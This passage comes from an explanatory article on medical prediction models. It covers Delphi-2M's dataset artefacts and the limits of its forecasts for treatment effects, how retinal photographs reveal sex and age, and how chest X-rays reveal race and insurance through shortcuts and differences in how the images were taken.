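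For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M's predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history already included another hospital record. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues concluded that some of it is an artefact of incomplete records. Anyone who had listed the data sources and their gaps before training could have foreseen this kind of pattern, though probably not its size.

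The held-out people come from the same Biobank, and their records have the same gaps, so the Danish data are a better check for this shortcut. Those diagnoses came from one national hospital register, so a hospital code doesn't indicate which sources are available. The model lost only a little accuracy there, which suggests that most of its average performance doesn't depend on the shortcut, but its rates for particular diseases may still be very inaccurate.

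Recruitment also skewed the data on deaths. Everyone in UK Biobank was alive when they joined, mostly between 40 and 70, so the data contain no earlier deaths. Smoking, alcohol and BMI were recorded on joining, so deaths in the raw data begin just after the tokens for these appear. A model could wrongly attribute the jump in deaths to those tokens, even to the one for never having smoked. The team tried to prevent this by moving the tokens at random, up to 20 years back or 40 years forward. They acknowledged that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight.

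The team left ethnic background and deprivation out of the training data, but the predicted disease rates still differed between ethnic groups and between levels of deprivation, in line with the recorded rates. The diagnoses and lifestyle tokens must therefore carry some information about both.

### Explaining the forecasts

Shmatko and colleagues first looked for explanations in the model's embeddings. Codes from the same chapter of the disease classification mostly clustered together, although the model had no information about chapters. This clustering follows from which items occur together, as it did with the vectors for lithium-ion cathodes. The embeddings for both types of diabetes were close to those for the eye and nerve damage they cause, and the embeddings for heart attack and septicaemia were close to the one for death. Other clusters reflected which source the diagnoses came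 from.

The researchers also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. It repeatedly replaces some tokens in a history with "no event" and measures how the predicted rates change. In one person, a series of digestive diseases had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Across the held-out group, cancers raised the predicted death rate for years, while the effect of septicaemia faded quickly. A conventional statistical analysis of the same records found the same difference, which makes the result more credible.

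These contributions show what the model's output depends on, but they don't identify causes. The estimated influence of one disease on another was often about as large as in the opposite direction. Few diseases cause each other equally, so this symmetry suggests that the model had largely learned which diagnoses occur together. The team warned against using the results to decide how to change someone's future health.

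*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, November 2026) catalogues what such a model represents in much more detail. The researchers trained a separate, related model of about the same size as Delphi-2M on UK Biobank, using masked tokens as in BERT. They then analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. About 15 to 21 of the 7,712 features in use were active at a time.

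Some features had a plausible medical meaning, such as asthma diagnosed in spring or appendicitis before the age of 30. Another feature responded almost only to self-reported illnesses dated 1 July. People often forget the exact date of an old illness, and the concentration on one day suggests that someone filled in the missing dates. When Antal and colleagues moved these events to 15 June, the feature switched off every time. When they moved other events to 1 July, it switched on in 90.6% of cases. The feature therefore represents a clerical convention, although the model was not given information about which diagnoses were self-reported.

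This doesn't show that Delphi-2M has the same feature, because the model in the atlas receives calendar dates and Delphi-2M receives only ages. The catalogue also varies between fits. When the team fitted the autoencoder to the same model three times, only 53% of the sufficiently active features appeared in at least two fits.

### Larger models and simple baselines

The largest models of this kind come from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, and its research partners. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) took the architecture of the language model Qwen2 and trained it from random starting values on the records of 118 million patients. The records included laboratory results, prescriptions, procedures and visits as well as diagnoses. The researchers represented time by adding tokens for the intervals between events, such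 as "1–5 minutes" or "3–6 months", so the model needed no special output for it. The three Comet models have between 62 million and 1 billion parameters. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, the program generates dozens of possible futures for the patient and counts how many contain that event.

Scores on most tasks improved with model size. The team compared Comet with logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and transformers, each trained for the specific task. The largest Comet model beat the best of these on most outcomes for patients starting a new diabetes drug, and on hospital readmission within 30 days, where its AUC was 0.770 against 0.717. It did worse on every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why. On first diagnoses in the general population, it had the higher AUC for only one of six diseases,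 though it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to the accuracy of positive predictions.

Comet also flagged many patients weeks before they were diagnosed, but Waxler and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested whether it did so before doctors suspected the disease. A doctor who suspects liver cancer orders certain tests, and those orders are in the record, so Comet's predictions may have been based on them.

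*DT-Transformer* (2026) adapts Delphi-2M's architecture and trains it on 57.1 million entries from the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. It reports a median AUC of 0.871 over 896 disease categories. That is well above Delphi-2M's 0.76, but the two figures come from different patients and sets of diseases, so they don't show which model is better.

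Whether the language-model design is necessary depends on how well simpler methods do with the same data. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually thorough test. It compared a transformer with 79 million parameters, trained on intensive-care records, with the best of 144 conventional set-ups. The best was LightGBM, another decision-tree method, which received simple summaries such as the latest, lowest and highest value of each measurement over the previous day. Over 19 outcomes, the transformer's average AUC was 0.836 and LightGBM's was 0.834. The transformer was better at predicting who would need a ventilator, and LightGBM was better at predicting death. On records from other US hospitals, the transformer scored 0.763 and LightGBM scored 0.734.

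The results for other data are similarly mixed. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer trained on sequences of blood tests beat XGBoost and logistic regression on six of eight outcomes. Its largest lead was for a group of bone-marrow disorders, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.60. For kidney disease it only equalled logistic regression, at 0.74. Strong simple baselines often match these models on a single task. The transformers' clearer advantage is that one model can handle many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind during training, while conventional methods need labelled examples and a new model for each.

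### Why a forecast doesn't show what a treatment would do

Researchers can't use Delphi-2M to estimate a drug's effect by adding the drug to a patient's record and generating the future again, because the model has no tokens for treatments. They could replace the token for smoking, but this would only compare smokers with non-smokers, who differ in many other ways, so it wouldn't show what happens to a smoker who quits.

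Models trained on treatment data have a deeper problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Doctors give drugs to people who need them, so a prescription is evidence of illness. Suppose that 30% of patients who receive a certain drug die, compared with 5% of those who don't. An accurate model will predict a higher risk of death when the drug appears in a record, even if the drug saves lives. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the forecasts are already accurate for the patients who usually get the drug.

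Lyu and colleagues tested for this by adding right and wrong treatments to the records. For patients with too much potassium in their blood, insulin is a correct treatment and potassium chloride would worsen the condition. The predicted chance that the next potassium reading would be below a set limit rose by 1.8 percentage points when they added insulin and by 1.3 points when they added potassium chloride. In all four situations where they compared a right treatment with its opposite, adding the opposite did not worsen the predicted outcome.

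The model did much better on side effects. Insulin raised the predicted chance of dangerously low blood sugar by 3.1 points, while the other drugs tested in that situation raised it by 0.6 at most. A stomach drug that should have had no effect on the measured values barely changed the forecasts. Confounding by indication would explain why the model did better on side effects, since doctors rarely prescribe a drug for them, so the prescription is little evidence of whether the patient was already likely to develop them. A standard statistical method applied to the same records made even larger errors on potassium and blood pressure, which suggests that the errors come from the records rather than the transformer.

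*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained their model, HealthFormer, on detailed measurements of blood, sleep, diet and body composition from over 15,000 volunteers. They then used it to simulate treatments from published randomised trials, in which chance decides who is treated, and compared its predictions with the trial results on 41 outcomes. The predicted direction was right for all 41, and the predicted size was within the trial's margin of error for 30. Scheduled measurements of volunteers may suffer less from confounding than hospital records, because hospital staff test and treat people when something is wrong. But most treatments that reach a trial are expected to help, so a model that had only learned that treated people tend to improve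 could get many of the directions right, even though it would fail the test with potassium chloride.

*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) treats forecasting how a patient's health will change, simulating a treatment and choosing between treatments as separate abilities that each need their own evidence. Delphi-2M's results in Britain and Denmark are evidence only of the ability to forecast.

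## Age and sex predicted from photographs of the retina

UK Biobank, the source of Delphi-2M's training data, also holds photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from about 68,000 volunteers. These fundus photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that gives the sharpest vision). Doctors use them to look for eye disease. In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could use fundus photographs to estimate a person's age to within about three years and to distinguish men from women, which eye doctors could not do. Other groups have since identified some of the differences between men's and women's retinas, but these don't fully account for the network's accuracy.

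### An existing network with new labels

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues used Inception-v3, a convolutional network built for everyday photographs. They took their training procedure from an earlier project on diabetic eye disease and mainly changed the labels. They trained one model to predict sex and smoking, and another to predict age, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar. For each prediction, they averaged the outputs of ten networks.

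The training data were 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 patients, 48,101 from UK Biobank and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The test sets contained 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. In this table, the baseline for numerical predictions is the error from guessing the average for everyone, and for yes-or-no predictions it is the AUC of a random guess.

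| Prediction | Test set | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, average error in years | UK Biobank | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Age, average error in years | EyePACS | 3.42 | 8.48 |
| Sex, AUC | Both | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking, AUC | UK Biobank | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure, average error in mmHg | UK Biobank | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| HbA1c, average error in percentage points | EyePACS | 1.39 | 1.67 |
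| Body mass index, average error | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller error for systolic pressure, 11.23 mmHg. Only the results for age and sex are strong. The predictions of HbA1c and body mass index are little better than guessing the average.

Doctors already knew that high blood pressure and smoking affect the vessels of the retina, so some success in predicting those was plausible, but they knew of no visible sign of a person's sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, called the result "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas". Other kinds of scan had suggested small differences between the sexes in the thickness of the retina, and an MRI study had described women's eyes as shaped more like a rugby ball, but these hints didn't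 imply an AUC of 0.97. Poplin and colleagues deliberately trained the network to predict sex, but their paper doesn't record how well they expected it to work.

### Replications

Both of Poplin's test sets came from the same sources as the training images, so they couldn't rule out a shortcut specific to those sources. Korot and colleagues, a group of doctors, provided a better check. They used a Google service that designs and trains a network without coding, and trained one to predict sex from about 174,000 UK Biobank photographs. The AUC was 0.93. Accuracy was 86.5% on later UK Biobank photographs but fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the camera was different and many patients had eye disease.

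Nearly all of this drop came from diseased eyes. At Moorfields, the network was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease. It therefore worked almost as well on healthy eyes from outside UK Biobank, so it probably did not rely on a shortcut specific to that dataset. It was also right for 77.0% of the UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

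Other groups trained new networks on other populations. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, used data from only 3,000 people from Qatar, but combined four photographs of each. They predicted age with an average error of 2.78 years and sex with an AUC of 0.97. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, obtained an AUC of 0.94 for sex in Singapore. Their network performed worse on people over 65, and worse on Indian participants than on Malay and Chinese participants.

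The choice of architecture seems to matter little. *The German National Cohort*, which describes a large health study, reports tests of seven standard networks, including two transformers. All seven networks had average errors for age between 2.96 and 3.18 years.

### What age and sex contribute to the other predictions

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years, and its AUC was 0.70. Age alone gave 0.66, and sex alone gave 0.57. The paper gives no AUC for age and sex together, but guessing would score 0.50, so age alone provides 0.16 of the network's 0.20 improvement over chance. Since a network can estimate age so well from the same photograph, it could have got most of its cardiac result by estimating age.

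The photograph added almost nothing to the patient details a doctor would already know. Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index together gave an AUC of 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised it to 0.73. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE, a European risk calculator, left the AUC at 0.72. Only 105 people in this test had a cardiac event, so each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, which is larger than most of these differences.

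In a more extreme case, Gerrits and colleagues trained a network that appeared to predict testosterone, explaining 54% of the variation between people, but it had learned to predict sex instead. Men have much more testosterone than women, so recognising sex would be enough to achieve this result. When the team trained and tested the network on women only, it explained 3% of the variation, and on men only it explained 4%. The smaller amount of data did not cause the drop, because training on a random half of the whole dataset still gave 48%.

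The network did better on systolic blood pressure in the same test, explaining 44% of the variation among women and 19% among men. Age still had a large influence. The network trained on everyone explained 40% of the variation overall, but only 4% among people over 50.

### Why a highlighted region is not a reason

Most attempts to explain the result for sex began with saliency maps, also called attention maps or heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affects the network's output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly, using the same calculus that training applies to the parameters. Another, occlusion, covers a small patch with a grey square, records the change in the output, and repeats this across the image. Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, in which a network learns during training how much weight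 to give each region.

The researchers showed three eye doctors 100 maps for each prediction, without revealing what the network was predicting. In the maps for sex, the doctors saw the optic disc highlighted in 78% and the vessels in 71%. In those for systolic blood pressure, they saw the vessels highlighted in 98%. In those for body mass index, they saw no specific pattern in 99%. The maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than Inception-v3, so they may not show what the main network relied on.

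Even a perfect map would show only which part of an image a network uses, not which feature of that part. If a network estimates the date of old portraits and the map highlights the collar, the network could be using the collar's cut, its fabric or the way its white paint has yellowed with age. Similarly, if the map highlights the optic disc, the network could be using the disc's size, shape, colour or edge, or the angles at which vessels leave it.

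Betzler and colleagues tested the importance of the optic disc on 649 photographs taken too far to the side to include it. The AUC for sex fell to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for disc-centred photographs of people under 65 and 0.86 for those of older people. This confirms that the disc and its surroundings help predict sex, and that the rest of the retina also contains some information about it.

### Measuring the retina by hand

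In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Yamashita and colleagues at Kagoshima University instead measured features that eye doctors already had names for. They took these measurements from photographs of 111 young adults and combined them using logistic regression to predict sex. The final formula used seven measurements of the colour beside the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the course of the arteries. In women the disc was more oval, the vessels ran closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc was greener. The abstract reports an accuracy of 77.9%, but later papers cite this figure as an AUC of 0.78.

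This explanation of the network has two problems. The team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 tests gives a significant result by chance. They also chose the measurements from clinical knowledge, so a difference between men and women may be real without being the one the network uses.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied in a letter with the same title. They had trained their own network on UK Biobank to predict sex, with an accuracy of 82.9%, and used it to test explanations that colleagues had suggested. One explanation was that each cell in a typical woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes, more or less at random, and the resulting patchwork might be visible in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. The network still classified 33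 of 36 of them as female, so the team rejected the idea.

They then made occlusion maps for 120 photographs. About 80% had a strong signal around the optic disc, and about half had one at the centre of the macula, the area around the fovea. The size of the disc and fovea and the distance between them did not distinguish men from women. The team looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with confidence and noticed that the angles between the vessels leaving the disc differed between the sexes. Yamashita and colleagues had arrived at the same feature independently, from the MRI study of eye shape.

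The groups disagreed about whether colour differs between the sexes. Dieck and colleagues found no difference, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their network still predicted sex well, so colour isn't essential. But its predictions for the processed photographs often differed from those for the raw ones, which suggests that colour also carries information about sex.

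### Generated images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a Google study by Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), tried to show what changes within a region. The researchers trained a network to classify the photographs. They then trained an image generator to redraw each photograph so that it looked like the original and received the same classification, which meant the generator had to represent the details the classifier used. A program adjusted the generator's internal settings one at a time and kept those that most affected the classification. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then compared images that differed in a single setting and tried to name the difference.

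The method recovered some known signs. Wider veins raised the predicted chance that a person smoked, and narrower arteries raised the predicted chance of high blood pressure. Making the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible raised the predicted chance that the person was male, although earlier research cited by the team suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that this result came from something particular to the dataset, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in it.

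However, the Kagoshima measurements are consistent with the network's results. The young men there had stronger tessellation, a pattern that appears when choroidal vessels show through the retina. This makes it less likely that a quirk of UK Biobank, which supplied the Google photographs, is the whole explanation.

The same study shows why a panel needs to consider causes outside the body. In photographs of the front of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. Some of Dieck's colleagues had half-jokingly suggested that the fundus networks were detecting mascara. That kind of suspicion was reasonable, although a fundus camera photographs through the pupil and should rarely record make-up.

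### Teaching people to see the difference

If researchers have correctly identified a visible cue, people should be able to learn it. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 participants averaged 54% and the best scored around 70%, with eye doctors doing no better than the other participants.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success. They trained a simple convolutional network on photographs of healthy eyes, then used it to alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like lines and a more prominent optic disc. The team drew 14 specific hypotheses from such pictures and tested them on separate photographs.

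Nine of these passed a first test on 100 new photographs, and five of the nine passed a second test on 400 more, this time with a correction for multiple testing. On average, the men's retinas had a greater total vessel length, more branches and more branching points. Their vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the ring around the optic disc was darker.

The team then showed 26 eye doctors and 31 other people pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, the scores rose to 65.9% and 66.2%. This is good evidence that at least some of the differences the participants learned to look for are real and visible.

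The AUC also comes from comparing pairs, so the trained participants' score is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. The network that supplied the hypotheses had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so people had learned to do nearly as well as that network, though far worse than Poplin's. Delavari and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 photographs to develop their network and deliberately chose a simple one. In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), they also trained a more complex network, which reached an AUC of 0.79 on one test set, but they used the simpler one for the pictures because its results were easier to interpret.

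### How much of the accuracy the named features recover

The most complete set of measurements comes from residents aged 40 and over of Kumejima, a Japanese island. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) combined 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy right eyes into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64. Taller people had more masculine retinas, but only because men are taller, as the correlation vanished within each sex. Longer eyes were slightly more masculine in both sexes, which fits the idea that some cues to sex come from the shape of the eye.

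*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern for smoking. Smokers had more masculine retinas than non-smokers overall, but not when men and women were analysed separately. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas, though this link disappeared when the team analysed all the factors together.

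The differences seem to grow during childhood. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), the group followed 109 schoolchildren and predicted their sex from the measurements with an accuracy of 56.3% at age 8.5 and 73.1% at age 11.5. They suggest that sex hormones may be responsible, but they didn't measure them.

The 2026 paper gives the formula's accuracy in Kumejima as 80.4%, compared with 97% for AI. The 97% is Poplin's AUC, and the 80.4% is probably an AUC too, because the index's averages of 0.35 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each sex, would give an AUC of about 0.81 but an accuracy of only about 74%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the 42 measurements improve on guessing by 0.30, a little under two-thirds of the 0.47 improvement from Poplin's network. The people trained by Delavari and colleagues achieved about a third of that improvement.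 These comparisons are rough because the studies used different populations and cameras, and the Kumejima team excluded eyes whose features they could not measure.

The missing part need not be a single sign that everyone has overlooked. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex, with averages d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The strongest of Delavari's five features, the number of branching points, had a d of 0.30, which gives an AUC of only 0.58. But n independent features of equal strength combine to give a separation of d√n. An AUC of 0.97 requires a separation of about 2.7, so 80 independent features as weak as this one would be enough. Delavari's features are not independent, since a retina with more branches also tends to have more branching points and a greater length of vessels.

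This arithmetic shows that many weak cues could explain the result, but a few strong cues that no one has named could also explain it. Researchers could measure how much the network depends on the named features by altering all of them at once in a set of photographs and seeing how far its AUC falls. Studies so far have altered features one at a time or measured them separately from the network, so the remaining accuracy is still unexplained.

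## Race, insurance and diet predicted from X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In 2022 a group led by Judy Gichoya of Emory University reported that standard networks could recognise it with very high accuracy. Other researchers have since trained networks to predict health insurance from chest X-rays and avoidance of beer from knee X-rays. Such predictions can come from differences in patients' bodies, in the machines that made the images, or in which patients go to which clinic, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which.

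### Race from chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used three published convolutional networks, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They added a new label, each patient's self-reported race, and included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were small or inconsistently recorded. The images came from three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory in Atlanta.

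The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when the team tested each network on the other two collections. Networks that distinguished only Black from White patients had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside sources, 0.81 on mammograms and 0.91 on neck X-rays.

The closest earlier study gave little reason to expect this result. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reported AUCs of 0.96 for sex and above 0.90 for age, but only 0.66 for race. It used data from 1,296 patients, compared with at least 53,000 in each of the later collections. Gichoya's team also suspected that the earlier training procedure had lowered the score for race.

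Race is a social category, and genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A network can therefore predict race only from something correlated with it, such as body composition, illness or how hospitals take the images. Gichoya and colleagues tried to identify this correlate by ruling out candidates.

### What the elimination tests rule out

The team first tested body-mass index (BMI), which alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. The image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among people of similar BMI, so differences in weight for height can't explain the result, though BMI doesn't measure where fat and muscle lie. For mammograms, breast density predicted race with an AUC of only 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age.

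Some diseases are more common in some groups, so the next possible cue was the diagnosis. A model given only the disease labels reached an AUC of 0.61 at best, while the image network scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on X-rays with no recorded abnormality. This rules out the labelled diseases as the main cue, but not illnesses that nobody labelled. A result in the paper's summary table fits less well with this conclusion. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, and the main text doesn't discuss the drop.

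Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. After the brightest part of the range was removed, the AUC for Black patients was still at least 0.94. The network can therefore predict race without the brightest pixels, but some bone may have remained visible below the cut-off. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached an AUC of only 0.65, so a simple combination of these factors doesn't explain the network's performance.

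The researchers then applied two kinds of filter to the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Low-pass filtering greatly reduced accuracy only when the image was very blurred. High-pass filtering left accuracy high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. So both the broad shapes and the fine detail carry some of the information. The network did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels.

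Finally, the team divided each image into nine patches. Removing any one of them made little difference, and in most cases a single patch gave almost the same accuracy as the whole image. A local cue such as a marker in the corner therefore can't explain the result, but a difference in exposure or in the software that adjusts contrast could, because it would affect every patch.

Accuracy also stayed high when the models were trained on images from one machine or one hospital, so differences between machines or hospitals are unlikely to explain it. Gichoya and colleagues added that two of the collections came from places where staff X-rayed everyone in the same way, "presumably independently of race". Later work has cast doubt on that presumption. All three collections are also American, so the outside tests could miss the effect of a practice that American hospitals share.

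### Partial explanations since 2022

A patient who can stand for a chest X-ray usually faces the detector while the beam passes from back to front. For a patient in bed, staff often bring a portable machine and send the beam from front to back. *CheXmask*, a dataset of lung outlines, notes that front-to-back images tend to come from hospitalised patients and often contain cables. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, notes that the choice of view is closely associated with the patient's condition. Images from a single hospital therefore differ by type of patient.

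*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined how technical settings, such as the view, affect the recognition of race. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), these settings contribute a great deal. Part of the apparent racial signal therefore came from how the X-rays were taken rather than from patients' bodies.

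Decision trees trained on histograms of pixel brightness recognised race with an AUC of 0.77. A histogram records how many pixels have each level of brightness but not where they are, so it contains no anatomy. Gichoya's team had obtained an AUC of only 0.50 from average brightness, so the useful information must be in how brightness is spread around the average. Because body composition and exposure settings both affect that spread, the histogram result doesn't show which of them explains the predictions.

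*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) came closer to locating the signal, using heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank volunteers matched for age and sex. All the scans came from one site and one model of scanner, so a network couldn't use differences between hospitals to recognise race. Its accuracy was 96%, where guessing would give 50%. Cropping the images tightly around the heart lowered accuracy to 55%, while blurring only the heart lowered it to 91%.

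The signal was therefore mostly outside the heart. Heat maps highlighted areas such as the fat under the skin in 42% of the test images, and image artefacts in 50%. The artefacts can also reflect anatomy, because layers of skin and fat may reappear as faint echoes elsewhere in an MRI image. BMI also differed, at 28.6 for Black volunteers and 26.9 for White volunteers. Fat is a plausible explanation for the result on these scans, but they are MRI scans, not X-rays, and the test set had only 84 people.

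Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping on chest X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 to diagnose diseases on MIMIC-CXR and then used a probe to predict race. They repeated this with images prepared in three ways:

| Preparation of the images | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Mask over everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
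| Crop to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The paper recommends cropping because it made race harder to recognise with almost no loss in diagnosis. The table supports this only for the outside hospital, since cropping made no difference on MIMIC-CXR. The table also shows that this diagnostic network retained little racial information. The probe's AUC was about 0.64, far below that of Gichoya's networks, which were trained to recognise race.

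Differences in patients' bodies and in how the X-rays were taken partly explain the capability, but no one has yet shown how much of the original accuracy remains after accounting for view, exposure and body fat together.

### Insurance from normal chest X-rays

Insurance type is harder to explain by differences in the body, because it depends on income, employment and the law. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained three published networks to distinguish patients with public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) from those with private insurance. They excluded any image with a recorded abnormality or a medical device. They also excluded patients aged 65 or over, because Medicare covers most Americans of that age. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

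The best network, DenseNet-121, had an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. The other two networks scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the team assigned the insurance labels at random, all three scored about 0.5, so the original scores didn't come from a fault in the procedure.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the networks were only recognising age, race and sex. A model given only these three facts scored 0.59. DenseNet-121 trained on White patients alone still scored 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.65 on CheXpert, so the networks were not relying mainly on race. The role of age is less certain, because the team recorded it in three broad brackets and a network can estimate it much more precisely from an X-ray.

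The paper suggests that stress, nutrition and access to care may gradually alter bones, fat and blood vessels. It accepts that differences in equipment and care could also explain the result, but favours bodily changes because the result was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital. This argument is weak because MIMIC-CXR supplied almost six times as many images, which the paper itself gives as the likely reason for the higher score. The team also kept both back-to-front views and front-to-back views, which are typically used for patients in bed, so a network could have learned that these patients are more often on public insurance.

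The networks may also have predicted insurance from signs of illness. Americans under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through disability, so the publicly insured group included people with long-term conditions that the X-ray labels don't cover. Matching patients by view, ward and medical history would test these explanations. The study trained and tested on each collection separately, so applying a network trained in Boston to patients at Stanford would be another test.

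### Beer, refried beans and shortcuts

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They chose these traits because a knee can't plausibly reveal them. The team's institution, Dartmouth Health, described the accuracy as surprising in its announcement, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, and attributed it to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

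A network can predict diet by recognising a clinic's X-ray equipment, even if the knees contain no information about diet. In an invented example, two clinics X-ray 1,000 people each, and 700 people at one clinic eat refried beans but only 400 at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic will give a random bean-eater a higher score than a random avoider in 42% of pairs, a lower score in 12%, and the same score in 45%. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.65, which is close to the scores for insurance.

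The clinic's equipment is a shortcut here, a pattern that is easy to detect in the images and correlates with the label in the training data. A network can learn to rely on a shortcut, but the shortcut fails on data where that correlation is absent or reversed.

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which the patients with heart failure were disproportionately over 63. On test data without this skew, the AUC was only 0.66. It rose to 0.84 when they trained most of the network on pneumonia, using data without the skew, and adjusted only the last layer for heart failure. They also pointed out that an association need not be harmful. Older people are at greater risk of pneumonia, so a network that takes age into account may work well in many hospitals.

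COVID-19 detectors are a well-known real case of shortcut learning, and the US National Academies list *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) among their examples of it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, describes COVID-19 models that had learned which institution an image came from instead of features of the disease. If all the infected patients in a dataset come from one hospital and all the others from another, a model can get a perfect score just by recognising the hospital.

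Removing a shortcut can be difficult. Hill's team had only marginal success, because a network that could no longer use one cue would learn another that it hadn't used before. The review *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

### Separating bodies, recordings and social patterns

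The possible sources of a prediction overlap. A patient with poor insurance may see a doctor late and be sicker, which changes the body, and may then have an X-ray in bed, which changes the recording. Several tests can nonetheless narrow down the source:

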